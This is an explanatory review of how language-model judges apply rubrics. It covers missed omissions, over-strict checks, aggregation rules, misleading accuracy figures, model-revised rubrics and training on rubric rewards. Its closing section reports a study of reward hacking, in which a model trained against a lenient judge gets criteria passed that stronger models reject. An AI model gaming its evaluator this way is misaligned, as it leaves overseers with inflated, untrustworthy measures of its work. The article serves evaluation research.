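Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 24.6 percent of the incomplete notes and only 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent, respectively. The methods did far better than an open question, but most omissions still went unnoticed.

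A rubric with specific checks lists the facts in advance, but only those its author thought of. Asgari and colleagues tested that limit by adding one more real weakness to each inventory after the rubrics were finished. The hand-written checks passed all 12 reports that left out the new weakness.

Sometimes a rubric both omits the criterion that matters and requires something unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, another kind of database. No program can realistically do this. The human rubric required an answer to say so and to cover a clearly defined subset of queries. A generated rubric instead required particular software libraries and coverage of "all cases." It led the judge to prefer a partial converter that claimed to handle everything over an honest answer with a limited scope.

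### When one doubtful answer sinks the work

Asgari and colleagues also used two public datasets in which people had judged whether each text was acceptable. From SummEdits, they took 146 summaries of chats and meetings, half of them consistent with the original conversation. From RAGTruth, they took 160 answers and news summaries that language models had written from supplied sources. Half of these contained a hallucination, meaning a claim the source didn't support.

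Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance. The table shows Sonnet's results as the checklist grew.

| Method | SummEdits: good summaries passed | SummEdits: bad summaries caught | RAGTruth: faithful texts passed | RAGTruth: hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
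| 10 checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, a longer checklist caught more bad summaries but also rejected more good ones, a tradeoff that could be worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm. On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten nearly halved the share of faithful texts that passed, while raising the share of hallucinations caught by only 2.5 percentage points.

One of the RAGTruth questions was why Oracle had two chief executives. According to the supplied passages, Larry Ellison had stepped down, and Safra Catz and Mark Hurd would share the job. One answer gave this as the reason, and the human annotators accepted it. The judge failed it on two checks, one against conclusions that go beyond the source and the other against answers the source doesn't support. The passages never state that Ellison's departure was the reason, so a literal reader can defend both verdicts.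 But anyone who answers a question from several passages has to make small inferences like this. The judge failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions on the check against going beyond the source.

Sonnet passed 75.0 percent of the faithful texts when it read the ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, compared with 41.2 percent when it answered the same checks separately and a text had to pass them all. A judge that gives one overall verdict can treat a borderline inference as minor, but with separate checks a single "no" fails the text. The paragraph format didn't help the correct security reports, probably because a report with no recommendation clearly fails the check that requires one.

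The rule for combining answers can matter more than the wording of the checks. If every check must pass, each one adds a small risk that a wrong "no" will fail a correct answer. One generated rubric passed only 5.6 percent of correct security reports under that rule. When the researchers kept the judge's answers but allowed one "no", it passed 69.4 percent.

The lenient rule can compensate for unnecessary checks, but it isn't a good default because it can let flawed work pass when every check is necessary. In the payroll example, three of the four flawed reports each failed only one hand-written check. One missed the logging problem, one invented a weakness, and one exaggerated the consequences. All three would have passed if the rule had allowed one "no".

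Rubrics that award points can also go wrong by giving essential criteria too little weight. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined the weights in 60 rubrics written by human experts. In 10 of the 48 they could score, the weights tended to be higher for criteria considered less essential by a panel of five expert characters played by GPT-5.5. On average, a piece of work that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion could still earn 95 percent of the total score. Real experts might disagree with the panel about what is essential, but any long list of weighted criteria risks giving a high score to work that fails an essential one.

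A single criterion can contain its own rule for combining requirements. If a criterion awards 6 points for giving "all of" three warnings, an answer with two of them gets nothing, but it would get 4 points if each warning were a separate 2-point criterion. If the criterion asks for "at least one of" the warnings, an answer with only one gets all 6 points instead of 2. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria and had the same judge mark the same answers again. On the affected medical conversations, splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points, and splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered them by 8.4 points in one set-up and by up to 15.9 in another. Which version is right depends on the case. If any one of three drugs would treat the patient, an answer that names one deserves full marks.

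These choices don't always affect comparisons. Splitting the criteria changed the scores of six models but not their ranking. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports that different weights and groupings of the same criteria gave no consistent gain in accuracy. That paper compared ways of averaging scores, which usually give similar results. Allowing one failed check instead of none is a much bigger change.

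Some rubrics have no rule for trading one criterion against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two correct answers to a simple comparison of numbers, one complete but wordy and the other concise but incomplete. If the rubric lists completeness and concision without ranking them, it doesn't determine a winner, and the paper argues that a sound judge should decline to name one. Judges often pick one anyway, using criteria of their own. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the judge chose the one that better fitted "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.

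### A rubric that fails everything can score 89 percent

A developer who tests a judge on labelled work may not notice that it fails almost every correct report. People often build test sets by planting defects, so most of the items are flawed. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, then depends mostly on how many flawed items the judge catches.

On a larger set of 108 reports, the generated rubric that passed 5.6 percent of correct reports caught 98.6 percent of flawed ones. If nine items in ten are flawed, its accuracy is

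0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% = 89.3%

On a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports, accuracy is (98.6% + 5.6%) / 2, or about 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The hand-written rubric passed 97.2 percent of the correct reports in the larger set and caught 83.3 percent of the flawed ones. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures and adds a judge that fails every report without reading it.

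| Share of the test set that is flawed | Generated rubric | Hand-written rubric | Fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 80% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 94% | 84% | 95% |

The generated rubric starts to outperform the hand-written one when about 86 percent of the items are flawed. Asgari and colleagues put this crossover at 80 percent, but their published rates give the higher figure. When 90 percent are flawed, the judge that reads nothing outperforms both.

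The remedy is to report how much correct work passes and how much flawed work the judge catches, as two separate figures. If a developer needs a single number, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of the two, which doesn't change with the mixture. They derive it from Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing:

*J* = share of correct work passed + share of flawed work caught − 1

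*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is also the fraction of the difference between two systems' rates of correct reports that remains in their pass rates. Suppose system A writes correct reports 50 percent of the time and system B 70 percent. The generated rubric passes 5.6 percent of correct reports and 1.4 percent of flawed ones, so A's pass rate is 3.5 percent and B's is 4.3 percent. The 20-point gap shrinks to 0.8 points because *J* is only 0.042. With the hand-written rubric, *J* is 0.805, and the pass rates are about 57 and 73 percent.

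This calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both systems, but over-demanding checks can easily make the rates differ. If system A always ends its reports with recommended fixes and B never does, the generated rubric may rank A first even though B is right more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises developers comparing models to report the difference in *J* and to justify any assumption that the error rates are the same for both.

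Two good overall figures can hide a problem with one kind of work. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes rubric changes that kept the same criteria and passed the usual tests but reduced a judge's accuracy on particular subjects by up to 27.9 percent.

### Which check is to blame?

A developer who knows that a rubric fails too much correct work then has to find the checks responsible. Counting how many reports each check fails isn't enough, because several checks may fail the same report. Asgari and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks, and the result is a failed report.

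Suppose the judge has already marked a report, and we add the checks to an empty rubric one at a time in random order. The report passes at first, fails as soon as a check marked "no" is added, and keeps failing whichever checks are added later. A check's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which adding it turns the pass into a fail.

A check that the judge answered "yes" never causes the failure, so its share is zero. If *n* checks have a "no", each comes first among them equally often, so each gets 1/*n*. The shares add up to 1, so they account for the whole failure.

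The share counts as credit when the report is flawed, because it deserved to fail, and as blame when the report is correct. In this constructed example, one flawed report and one correct report both fail a rubric of three checks. The flawed report doesn't mention that logging is off, and neither report recommends a fix, though the task doesn't require one.

| Check | Flawed report | Correct report | Credit | Blame |
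|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the public payroll folder? | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Does it say that logging is off? | No | Yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Does it recommend a fix? | No | No | 1/2 | 1 |

The third check failed both reports, so it would look like the most useful of the three if the developer only counted failures. The attribution, however, traces the wrong verdict entirely to this check. If the developer deletes it, the correct report passes and the flawed one still fails because of the second check. Deleting the second check instead would leave both verdicts unchanged, but the flawed report would then fail for the wrong reason, and its writer could pass by adding a recommendation without mentioning the logs.

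The example also shows two limits of the method. The third check gets half the credit for catching an unrelated flaw, because the calculation uses only the verdicts and not the reasons for them. The first check gets no credit because the sample contained no report that missed the payroll folder, although the check would be essential for such a report. A developer who deleted every check without credit would remove the protection against rare faults.

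The shares also change whenever the rubric does. If two checks both catch the same flaw, the developer can safely delete either one but not both, so they have to recalculate after each deletion. This takes almost no computation, because the software can reuse the judge's stored answers. Reusing them assumes that removing one check wouldn't change the judge's answers to the others. When Asgari and colleagues moved checks between shorter and longer lists, 2.1 to 3.5 percent of the answers changed, about as many as when they reran the same rubric. Their equal split also suits a rule that counts every check the same, whereas weighted criteria would usually have unequal shares.

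In the set of 108 reports, the 72 hand-written checks flagged 60 flawed reports and one correct report. The 92 checks in the generated rubric flagged 34 of the 36 correct reports.

### Qualities that no criterion covers

Some qualities are hard to write down as criteria. An essay can have evidence for every claim and a clear structure, yet lack a distinctive voice. A teacher would notice this, but a judge asked "Does the essay have a distinctive voice?" has little to go on beyond its own taste. More precise checks, such as whether the writer uses the first person or varies the sentence length, are easy to verify, but an essay can easily pass them without having any voice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no checks favour what a judge can verify and may miss gradations of quality in creative writing.

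The criterion "Are all the facts correct?" is clear, but the judge may have nothing to check the facts against. In Dixit and Hosseini's study, the majority of models classified 20.6 percent of the physicians' criteria as requiring a fact to be checked without supplying a reference, a source or a way to verify it. A rubric can instead test faithfulness to a supplied source, as the RAGTruth checks do, but the source may be wrong or out of date. The passages about Oracle date from 2014, so an answer that follows them could give a reader today the wrong names.

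A judge can sometimes rely on what it learned in training. Fox and colleagues gave one of their judges medical texts with errors that physicians had labelled, and no source to check them against. It rated the flawed text below the corrected version about 83 percent of the time. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the error-free texts, it caught only about half of the flawed ones. To verify a recent or obscure fact, the judge would need a search tool or the correct answer in the rubric.

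The rubric's author can add an open criterion, such as "Does the work have any other serious fault?" or "How good is it overall?", but the evidence that this helps is mixed. One of the rubrics that Asgari and colleagues tested included a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. With Sonnet as the judge, this check caught all 12 reports that left out the weakness nobody had planned for. However, Opus had written the check after seeing labelled reports from four of the 12 systems, which gave it some indication that such omissions mattered. The inventories were also only a few lines long, so the judge could compare every line with the report. In Fox and colleagues' study, the judges had to find omissions from whole consultations, and an open question about completeness hardly worked.

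An open criterion about overall quality also lets each judge apply its own standard again. On the generic scale with a pass mark of 5, Haiku passed 12.5 percent of the correct security reports, Sonnet 56.2 percent and Opus 79.2 percent. The specific checks had nearly eliminated such differences.

The aggregation rule also limits what an open criterion can do. If every check must pass, adding an open criterion can fail more work but can't rescue a good report that fails an unnecessary check. In a weighted sum, a criterion worth 10 percent of the marks can remove at most that 10 percent, even for a fault that makes the work useless. Chen and colleagues argue that some situations are fundamentally unsuited to rubrics, and judging work whose main merit is its voice may be one of them.

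A more modest option is to leave the open criterion out of the score. The judge could mark the listed criteria and then comment briefly on anything important those criteria don't cover. In the library example, the comment could point out the circular last sentence. If the same comment kept appearing on different pieces of work, the teacher would have a good reason to write a new criterion.

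## Can a model write or repair the rubric it judges by?

People often find out what they want from a piece of work only while they are marking it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, nine developers of language-model products used a tool called EvalGen to check a model's descriptions of people and organisations mentioned in tweets. EvalGen suggested yes/no criteria and wrote several versions of a test for each one. The participants edited the criteria and graded some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the version of each test that best matched their grades.

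Grading led participants to add some criteria, redefine others and change grades they had already given. Even the two who graded a few outputs before choosing any criteria made changes later. So a rubric that someone writes before seeing any work will probably need repair. People may be tempted to leave that repair to a model, because it can review a rubric in seconds.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chose criteria without asking anyone. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four tests caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49 percent. Both wrongly failed 39 percent of the good ones. On notes from medical calls, both caught 33 percent of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three tests instead of five. The researchers had chosen EvalGen's criteria themselves, after grading every output, so an ordinary user might not do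 as well.

### Advice for people who write rubrics

In iRULER, a person writes the rubric and a model advises by judging the draft against a "rubric-of-rubrics". Its three criteria are whether the rubric covers what matters for the task, has distinct levels, and uses descriptive wording. Bai and colleagues asked 36 people to write two rubrics each from scratch, one for social media adverts and one for public speaking. They randomly assigned 12 people to each of the three kinds of feedback from their writing experiment. The table shows the finished rubrics' average scores out of 100 and participants' ratings of the feedback on a scale from −3 to +3.

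| Measure | Text feedback | Read-only rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, rubric-based judge | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Final score, text-based judge | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.1 |
| Helpfulness | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Correctness | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The iRULER group's rubrics scored significantly higher than the other two groups' on both measures. But the groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three separate criteria, or in how long they took.

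People who saw only scores on the rubric-of-rubrics found them less helpful than a general comment, though the paper doesn't report whether the difference was significant. In the writing experiment, the read-only rubric did slightly better than text. Perhaps an essay writer can guess what a low score for vocabulary means, while someone new to rubrics doesn't know what to change after a low score for "level distinction".

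The main weakness is the measure of success, because GPT-4.1 gave the feedback, wrote improved rubrics that iRULER users could adopt with one click, and then scored the results. The English tutors who checked the model's scores marked only essays, so nobody has shown that experts would prefer the iRULER group's rubrics. Nobody used the finished rubrics to mark adverts or speeches either. A rubric can require something the task doesn't need even if its levels are distinct and well worded.

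In a smaller study, six people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text straight away and then went back to revise it an average of 1.9 times. One said that using the rubric at once "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away", but also found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the text together. The study had no comparison group, but the comment fits Shankar and colleagues' observation that people repair criteria by trying them on real work.

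### Do other models understand a generated rubric?

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write their own criteria for judging conversations, news summaries, biomedical summaries and answers to instructions. The models usually produced five to eight criteria, each with a definition and a scale. The researchers then gave the rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to the other models and measured how well the resulting scores agreed.

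On conversations, the judges agreed well on Llama's criteria, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81. Alpha for GPT-4o's criteria varied more, from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On biomedical summaries, alpha was 0.18 or lower for every criterion from either model, and negative for several. The judges apparently interpreted even a basic criterion such as "relevance" differently.

The poor results on biomedical summaries may have little to do with who wrote the rubric, though. When the same models applied criteria that people had written for those summaries, their scores had rank correlations of only −0.09 to 0.30 with human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on conversations. These models are now old and may not have known enough biomedicine to apply anyone's criteria for accuracy or terminology.

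A rubric can also be worded clearly enough for different models to apply it the same way and still have the wrong criteria. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus apply six versions of their checklists for cloud security reports, Haiku and Opus each agreed with Sonnet on at least 97 percent of checks. Yet one of those versions failed nearly every correct report.

### When a model reviews a rubric

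That rubric began as Asgari and colleagues' hand-written checks, which passed 97.2 percent of correct reports. They asked a model to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. The model revised the rubric over four rounds without seeing any reports or human verdicts. When Opus did the revising, only 5.6 percent of correct reports passed the final version.

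In the payroll example from the previous section, Opus turned six checks into nine. Three failed every correct report because they required the same unnecessary things as the rubric Opus wrote from scratch, such as a recommended fix or a minor point like resource locks. Each of the three looks like a sensible improvement in Opus's notes on its changes, and the instruction to look for gaps encouraged such additions.

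The researchers also ran the review on a second rubric, which a model had corrected using human verdicts. Its open check for any other real weakness in the system had caught all 12 unexpected omissions. The table shows the effect of four rounds of review on each rubric.

| Reviser | Correct reports passed, hand-written rubric | Unexpected omissions caught, corrected rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 97.2% | 100% |
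| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, number of checks fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, could only delete or merge checks | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict, and the corrected one stopped catching omissions. Opus deleted the open check from nearly every system's rubric, calling it vague. Sonnet replaced it with a list of the weaknesses it knew about, which can't catch any others. In several cases Haiku wrote the expected answer into the check, telling the judge that the system had no further weakness.

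These edits were reasonable given what Opus had seen. The open check gave old access keys as an example of a weakness to look for, but Opus saw only the version of the system description without this problem. A person reviewing the rubric with the same information might also have removed the check.

Across all 12 runs, the revisers deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report and only two had wrongly failed a correct one. The count of 78 overstates the harm, because a revision that deleted a check often added another that caught the same flaw. After review, the corrected rubric still caught every flaw the researchers had originally planted and missed only the unexpected omissions. Still, a reviser that was removing the right checks would have deleted many more that failed correct reports.

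More tests don't help if the model writes them itself. Asgari and colleagues had the model write sample reports with the verdicts it expected, run the judge on them and revise the rubric wherever the judge's verdict differed from the expected one. The judge matched the expected verdict on at least 71 of the 72 samples in every round. But with this rubric, it passed only 5.6 percent of correct reports, because the model had put recommendations into every sample it considered good.

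### Correcting a rubric with human verdicts

A small number of human verdicts worked far better. The researchers showed 36 security reports from four of the 12 systems to Opus, each with a human pass or fail label, the judge's verdict and the judge's answer to every check. Opus had to work out the standard behind the labels and apply it to all 12 rubrics. It received no explanations and no labels for individual checks.

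If a report is labelled as a pass but the judge failed it for not recommending a fix, the model can infer that recommendations are optional. Opus did so, and it also made the minor points optional and added the open check for other weaknesses.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 46 summaries from SummEdits and 48 texts from RAGTruth, the two public datasets that people had labelled. Each table cell shows the share of good work that the judge passed, followed by the share of flawed work that it caught.

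| Rubric | Security reports | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Opus | 5.6% / 98.6% | 72.5% / 79.6% | 42.9% / 91.1% |
| Corrected with human verdicts | 83.3% / 100% | 78.4% / 81.6% | 71.4% / 89.3% |
| Then reviewed without verdicts | 80.6% / 84.7% | 58.8% / 85.7% | 48.2% / 94.6% |

The gain on RAGTruth is the most convincing, because people labelled the texts and the researchers tested the rubric on separate texts. On SummEdits, the corrected rubric passed only three more good summaries out of 51. The labels for the security reports came from the researchers' own design, and the figures in the table include the four systems that supplied them. On the other eight systems, the corrected rubric passed 75.0 percent of correct reports.

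Further review by Opus then undid most of the improvement on RAGTruth and left performance on SummEdits worse than before the improvement. The RAGTruth labels had shown that annotators forgave small errors in minor details. In its first review without labels, Opus added a strict check for every copied detail, explaining that a misquoted number is unfaithful even when the detail is minor. This standard is defensible but stricter than the one the annotators used.

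### Safeguards for automatic revisions

Asgari and colleagues then tested ways to decide which of a model's edits to accept:

- A regression test tries the new rubric on labelled reports from four systems. It rejects the whole revision if two more correct reports fail, two more flawed ones pass, or any unexpected omission gets through.
- A freeze stops the model from deleting or rewriting any check that came from a person or from human verdicts. It also blocks new checks that fail more than half of all reports, which requires no labels.
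- An attribution test uses the Shapley shares described in the previous section. It keeps any check that is the only one to catch a flawed report, and blocks additions and rewrites that would fail a correct one.
- A combined safeguard applies both the freeze and the attribution test.

They replayed ten of the revision runs with each safeguard and scored the results on the eight systems that hadn't supplied labels for the correction. The regression test rejected every revision in nine runs, restoring the original rubric. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed no verdicts in its four systems but cut the share of correct reports passed in the other eight from 95.8 to 70.8 percent.

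The freeze preserved the open check but allowed some harmful new checks that each failed fewer than half of the reports. The attribution test blocked most of those but also dropped the open check, and as a result only 25 to 50 percent of unexpected omissions were caught. Each system had just one report with such an omission, and the test had to ignore that report's label when scoring it, which left no evidence that the open check did anything.

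The combined safeguard did best. When revision started from the hand-written rubric, 91.7 to 95.8 percent of correct reports still passed, and when it started from the corrected rubric, the judge still caught every unexpected omission. The safeguard failed in one run, where Sonnet had rewritten the open check so heavily that the software treated it as a new one, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0 to 58.3 percent. On RAGTruth, the safeguard restored the corrected rubric's performance, and on SummEdits it recovered about half of the performance lost after Opus's review.

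These safeguards succeed mostly by rejecting changes, so a developer could get much the same result by not asking for a review. The attribution test also used labelled reports from every system, while correcting the rubric had needed them from only four. One run did improve the rubric. When Opus had to keep the number of RAGTruth checks fixed and the attribution test filtered its edits, the share of faithful texts passed rose from 71.4 to 85.7 percent and the share of hallucinations caught rose from 89.3 to 92.9 percent. With the same test but no fixed number of checks, the share of faithful texts passed fell to 58.9 percent.

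Restricting the model to deleting or merging checks is simpler and did not harm the security rubrics. On SummEdits, however, the merged checks were longer, and the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4 to 70.6 percent. That drop is only four summaries, so it could be due to chance.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Several judges applying one rubric will disagree more about some clauses than others. A developer could treat the disagreement as a sign of unclear wording and have a model rewrite the disputed clauses, without collecting any human verdicts. Han and Kim (*Agreement Without Alignment*, 2026) tested this idea on news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot conversations (USR). They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main experiment, in which they sent 129,770 requests to five judges: three Claude models,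 GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The software divided each rubric into clauses. All five judges then applied every clause to a sample of the work and explained their verdicts. For each clause, the software calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed. It then selected the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half of the rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each of these once, after seeing the cases the judges had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. Where possible, the software also attached examples that the judges had unanimously passed or failed.

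Adding examples to any clause might raise agreement, so a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show that choosing the disputed clauses mattered. Han and Kim therefore made a control rubric in which Opus followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 clauses drawn at random from the rest, the same number as in the targeted version. The control had examples on 16 of its rewritten clauses and the targeted version on only 12, so extra examples can't explain an advantage for the targeted version.

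The table shows the effect of the targeted rewriting. The measure of human agreement was Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

| Work | Inter-judge alpha, compared with original | Inter-judge alpha, compared with control | Human agreement, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
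| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another, and the control shows that this came from rewriting the disputed clauses in particular. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Neither kind of agreement changed significantly on the other two datasets after correction for multiple tests. This isn't surprising for HealthBench, because Opus rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those applied to 15 percent of the cases.

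The likely explanation is that the model can detect that a clause has two readings but has no information about which one the human experts intended. In the library example, suppose some judges think that a sentence about the cost of Sunday opening "serves the main claim", because a good argument deals with objections, and others think it doesn't. A model could remove the disagreement by adding a rule that sentences about drawbacks do not serve the claim. The judges would then all mark a pupil down for dealing with an objection, even though the teacher had asked for that.

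The 95 percent interval for the change in human agreement on SummEval runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small gain from such rewriting, or a somewhat larger loss. On all three datasets, human agreement was slightly higher when the randomly chosen clauses were rewritten than when the disputed ones were, but those differences could also be due to chance. A simple rewrite of the whole rubric did no detectable harm either, unlike the model-written elaborations that lowered agreement with experts in ResearchRubrics. The difference may be that Opus was told not to add new requirements.

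### Dropping criteria instead

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same signal to delete criteria. If all the judges agree about a criterion on *a* out of *n* pieces of work, its score is

(*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The added numbers keep a criterion from getting a perfect score on very little evidence. A criterion on which three judges agree for 8 of 10 pieces of work scores 9/12, or 0.75, and one on which they agree for 9 of 10 scores 0.83. With a threshold of 0.80, the software would drop the first criterion and keep the second. The method needs at least three judges, so it couldn't be used on the two datasets that had only two judges.

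On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, the judges' majority verdicts agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.604 before filtering and 0.743 after filtering at that threshold. This is some of the best evidence that models can improve a rubric without human labels, but the two figures cover different criteria. Suppose the judges match people 95 percent of the time on five easy criteria and 65 percent of the time on five hard ones. Dropping the hard ones raises the average from 80 to 95 percent without making any verdict more accurate. The rubric also no longer covers what the hard criteria tested, and those may be the criteria that most need an expert.

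On these legal tasks, a criterion's score correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well the judges matched people on it. The correlation was almost 0.6 on financial reports, where the reference verdicts came from a model. Consistent judges can also be too lenient. On the legal tasks, they gave positive verdicts 55.6 to 62.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for the human markers. Chen and colleagues say filtering doesn't fully remove this mismatch.

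The method also shortens rubrics by choosing the criteria that best separate the systems being compared. It borrows a model from educational testing in which the probability *P* of passing a criterion depends on the system's ability and the criterion's difficulty. A criterion's information is *d*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *d* is how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If *d* is 1, a criterion that a system passes half the time gives 0.25, and one it passes 95 percent of the time gives less than 0.05. On one group of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way reached a target correlation with the fuller rubric's ranking, compared with 131 chosen at random.

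Keeping only the criteria that distinguish between systems saves money when the aim is to rank them, but it is a poor way to choose criteria for feedback or safety. A check that every current system passes doesn't help rank them, so it would be dropped, even if it is the only one that would catch a system that started to recommend a dangerous drug.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses in a rubric, then using a few human verdicts or the original marking instructions to decide what those clauses should say. For example, a teacher could run three judges over a class's paragraphs, look only at the clauses they disagree on, and mark a few of the disputed paragraphs before changing any wording. The paragraphs marked by hand should include rare faults as well as common ones. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw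 in every setting, because with only one, their attribution test couldn't show that the open check was worth keeping.

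## Can AI systems be improved by training on rubric scores?

A judge's verdicts can help a model in two ways. Software can turn the failed criteria into written feedback, which a model uses to revise an answer or its instructions. It can also turn the verdicts into a reward, a number that a training algorithm uses as its measure of an output's quality. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

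### Revising instructions from failed checks

Rao and Callison-Burch tried the first method on an agent "skill", a set of written instructions for one kind of task. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, reviewed ten scientific papers, and Gemini 3 Flash marked the reviews against ten checks. Reviews written without any instructions scored 0.17 out of 1. The researchers then wrote one vague line of instructions, collected the checks that the reviews still failed, and had a model rewrite the instructions once.

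| Instructions | Gemini 3 Flash as grader | GPT-5.4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| The same line, revised once | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Both graders scored the revised instructions much higher than the vague line. It is unclear whether the revised instructions matched the expert's instructions, because the graders disagreed and there were only ten papers. The feedback also came from the same rubric used to score the result, so the test shows that a model can learn from a rubric how to satisfy it, but not that scientists would find the reviews more useful.

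### Turning a checklist into a reward

The usual reward for a weighted checklist is its weighted pass rate, so an answer that earns 7 of the 10 available points gets a reward of 0.7.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers get rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the results are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. A check that all four answers pass, or all four fail, has no effect on the model.

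Rao and Callison-Burch used this method to train Qwen3 4B on prompts with detailed instructions. Each prompt had about seven checks written by experts, and the judging cost only about $12. On 81 prompts that weren't used for training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers with full marks from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model hadn't just learned to pad them.

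However, the researchers tested ten versions of the model on those 81 prompts and reported the best, which probably exaggerates the gain. When GPT-5.4-mini judged a fresh set of answers, the gain was 0.023 and could have been due to chance.

### The co-scientist study

The best evidence that rubric rewards can produce work people prefer comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained a model to write research plans. Testing a plan by running the experiments is slow and expensive, so they scored plans against rubrics drawn from published papers. Llama 4 Maverick extracted up to three research goals from each paper, each with a reference solution and 15 requirements that a good plan should meet. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each list to ten requirements and chose the best goal from each paper. This gave 6,872 training examples from machine-learning papers. Experts later reviewed requirements from the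 rubrics and rated 84 percent of them necessary for a good plan.

Qwen3 30B wrote the plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Only the grader could see the requirements and the reference solution, which made grading easier than writing. The reward was the share of requirements the plan met, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. A plan that met eight of ten requirements in 800 words got −0.2. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

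Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of those.

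The improvement was uneven. The trained model's plans won 77 percent of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 73 percent on soundness, but only 44 percent on clarity and 36 percent on feasibility. The grader was supposed to penalise wasteful plans, and its efficiency scores rose during training, but efficiency got worse according to Claude Sonnet 4, which was used as a separate judge.

Tests on a smaller model suggest that the rubric's content mattered. Before training, the model's plans met 12.0 percent of the requirements, as marked by Claude. This rose to 20.9 percent when the reward used only general guidelines, 19.8 percent when it used only the specific requirements, and 29.7 percent when it used both. However, Claude also used both when marking, which favoured the model trained on both.

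### Higher scores for worse work

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing better work. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, because training reinforces any answer the judge credits, even by mistake.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the judge used in training passed criteria that stronger models rejected. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to pass. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly passed medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

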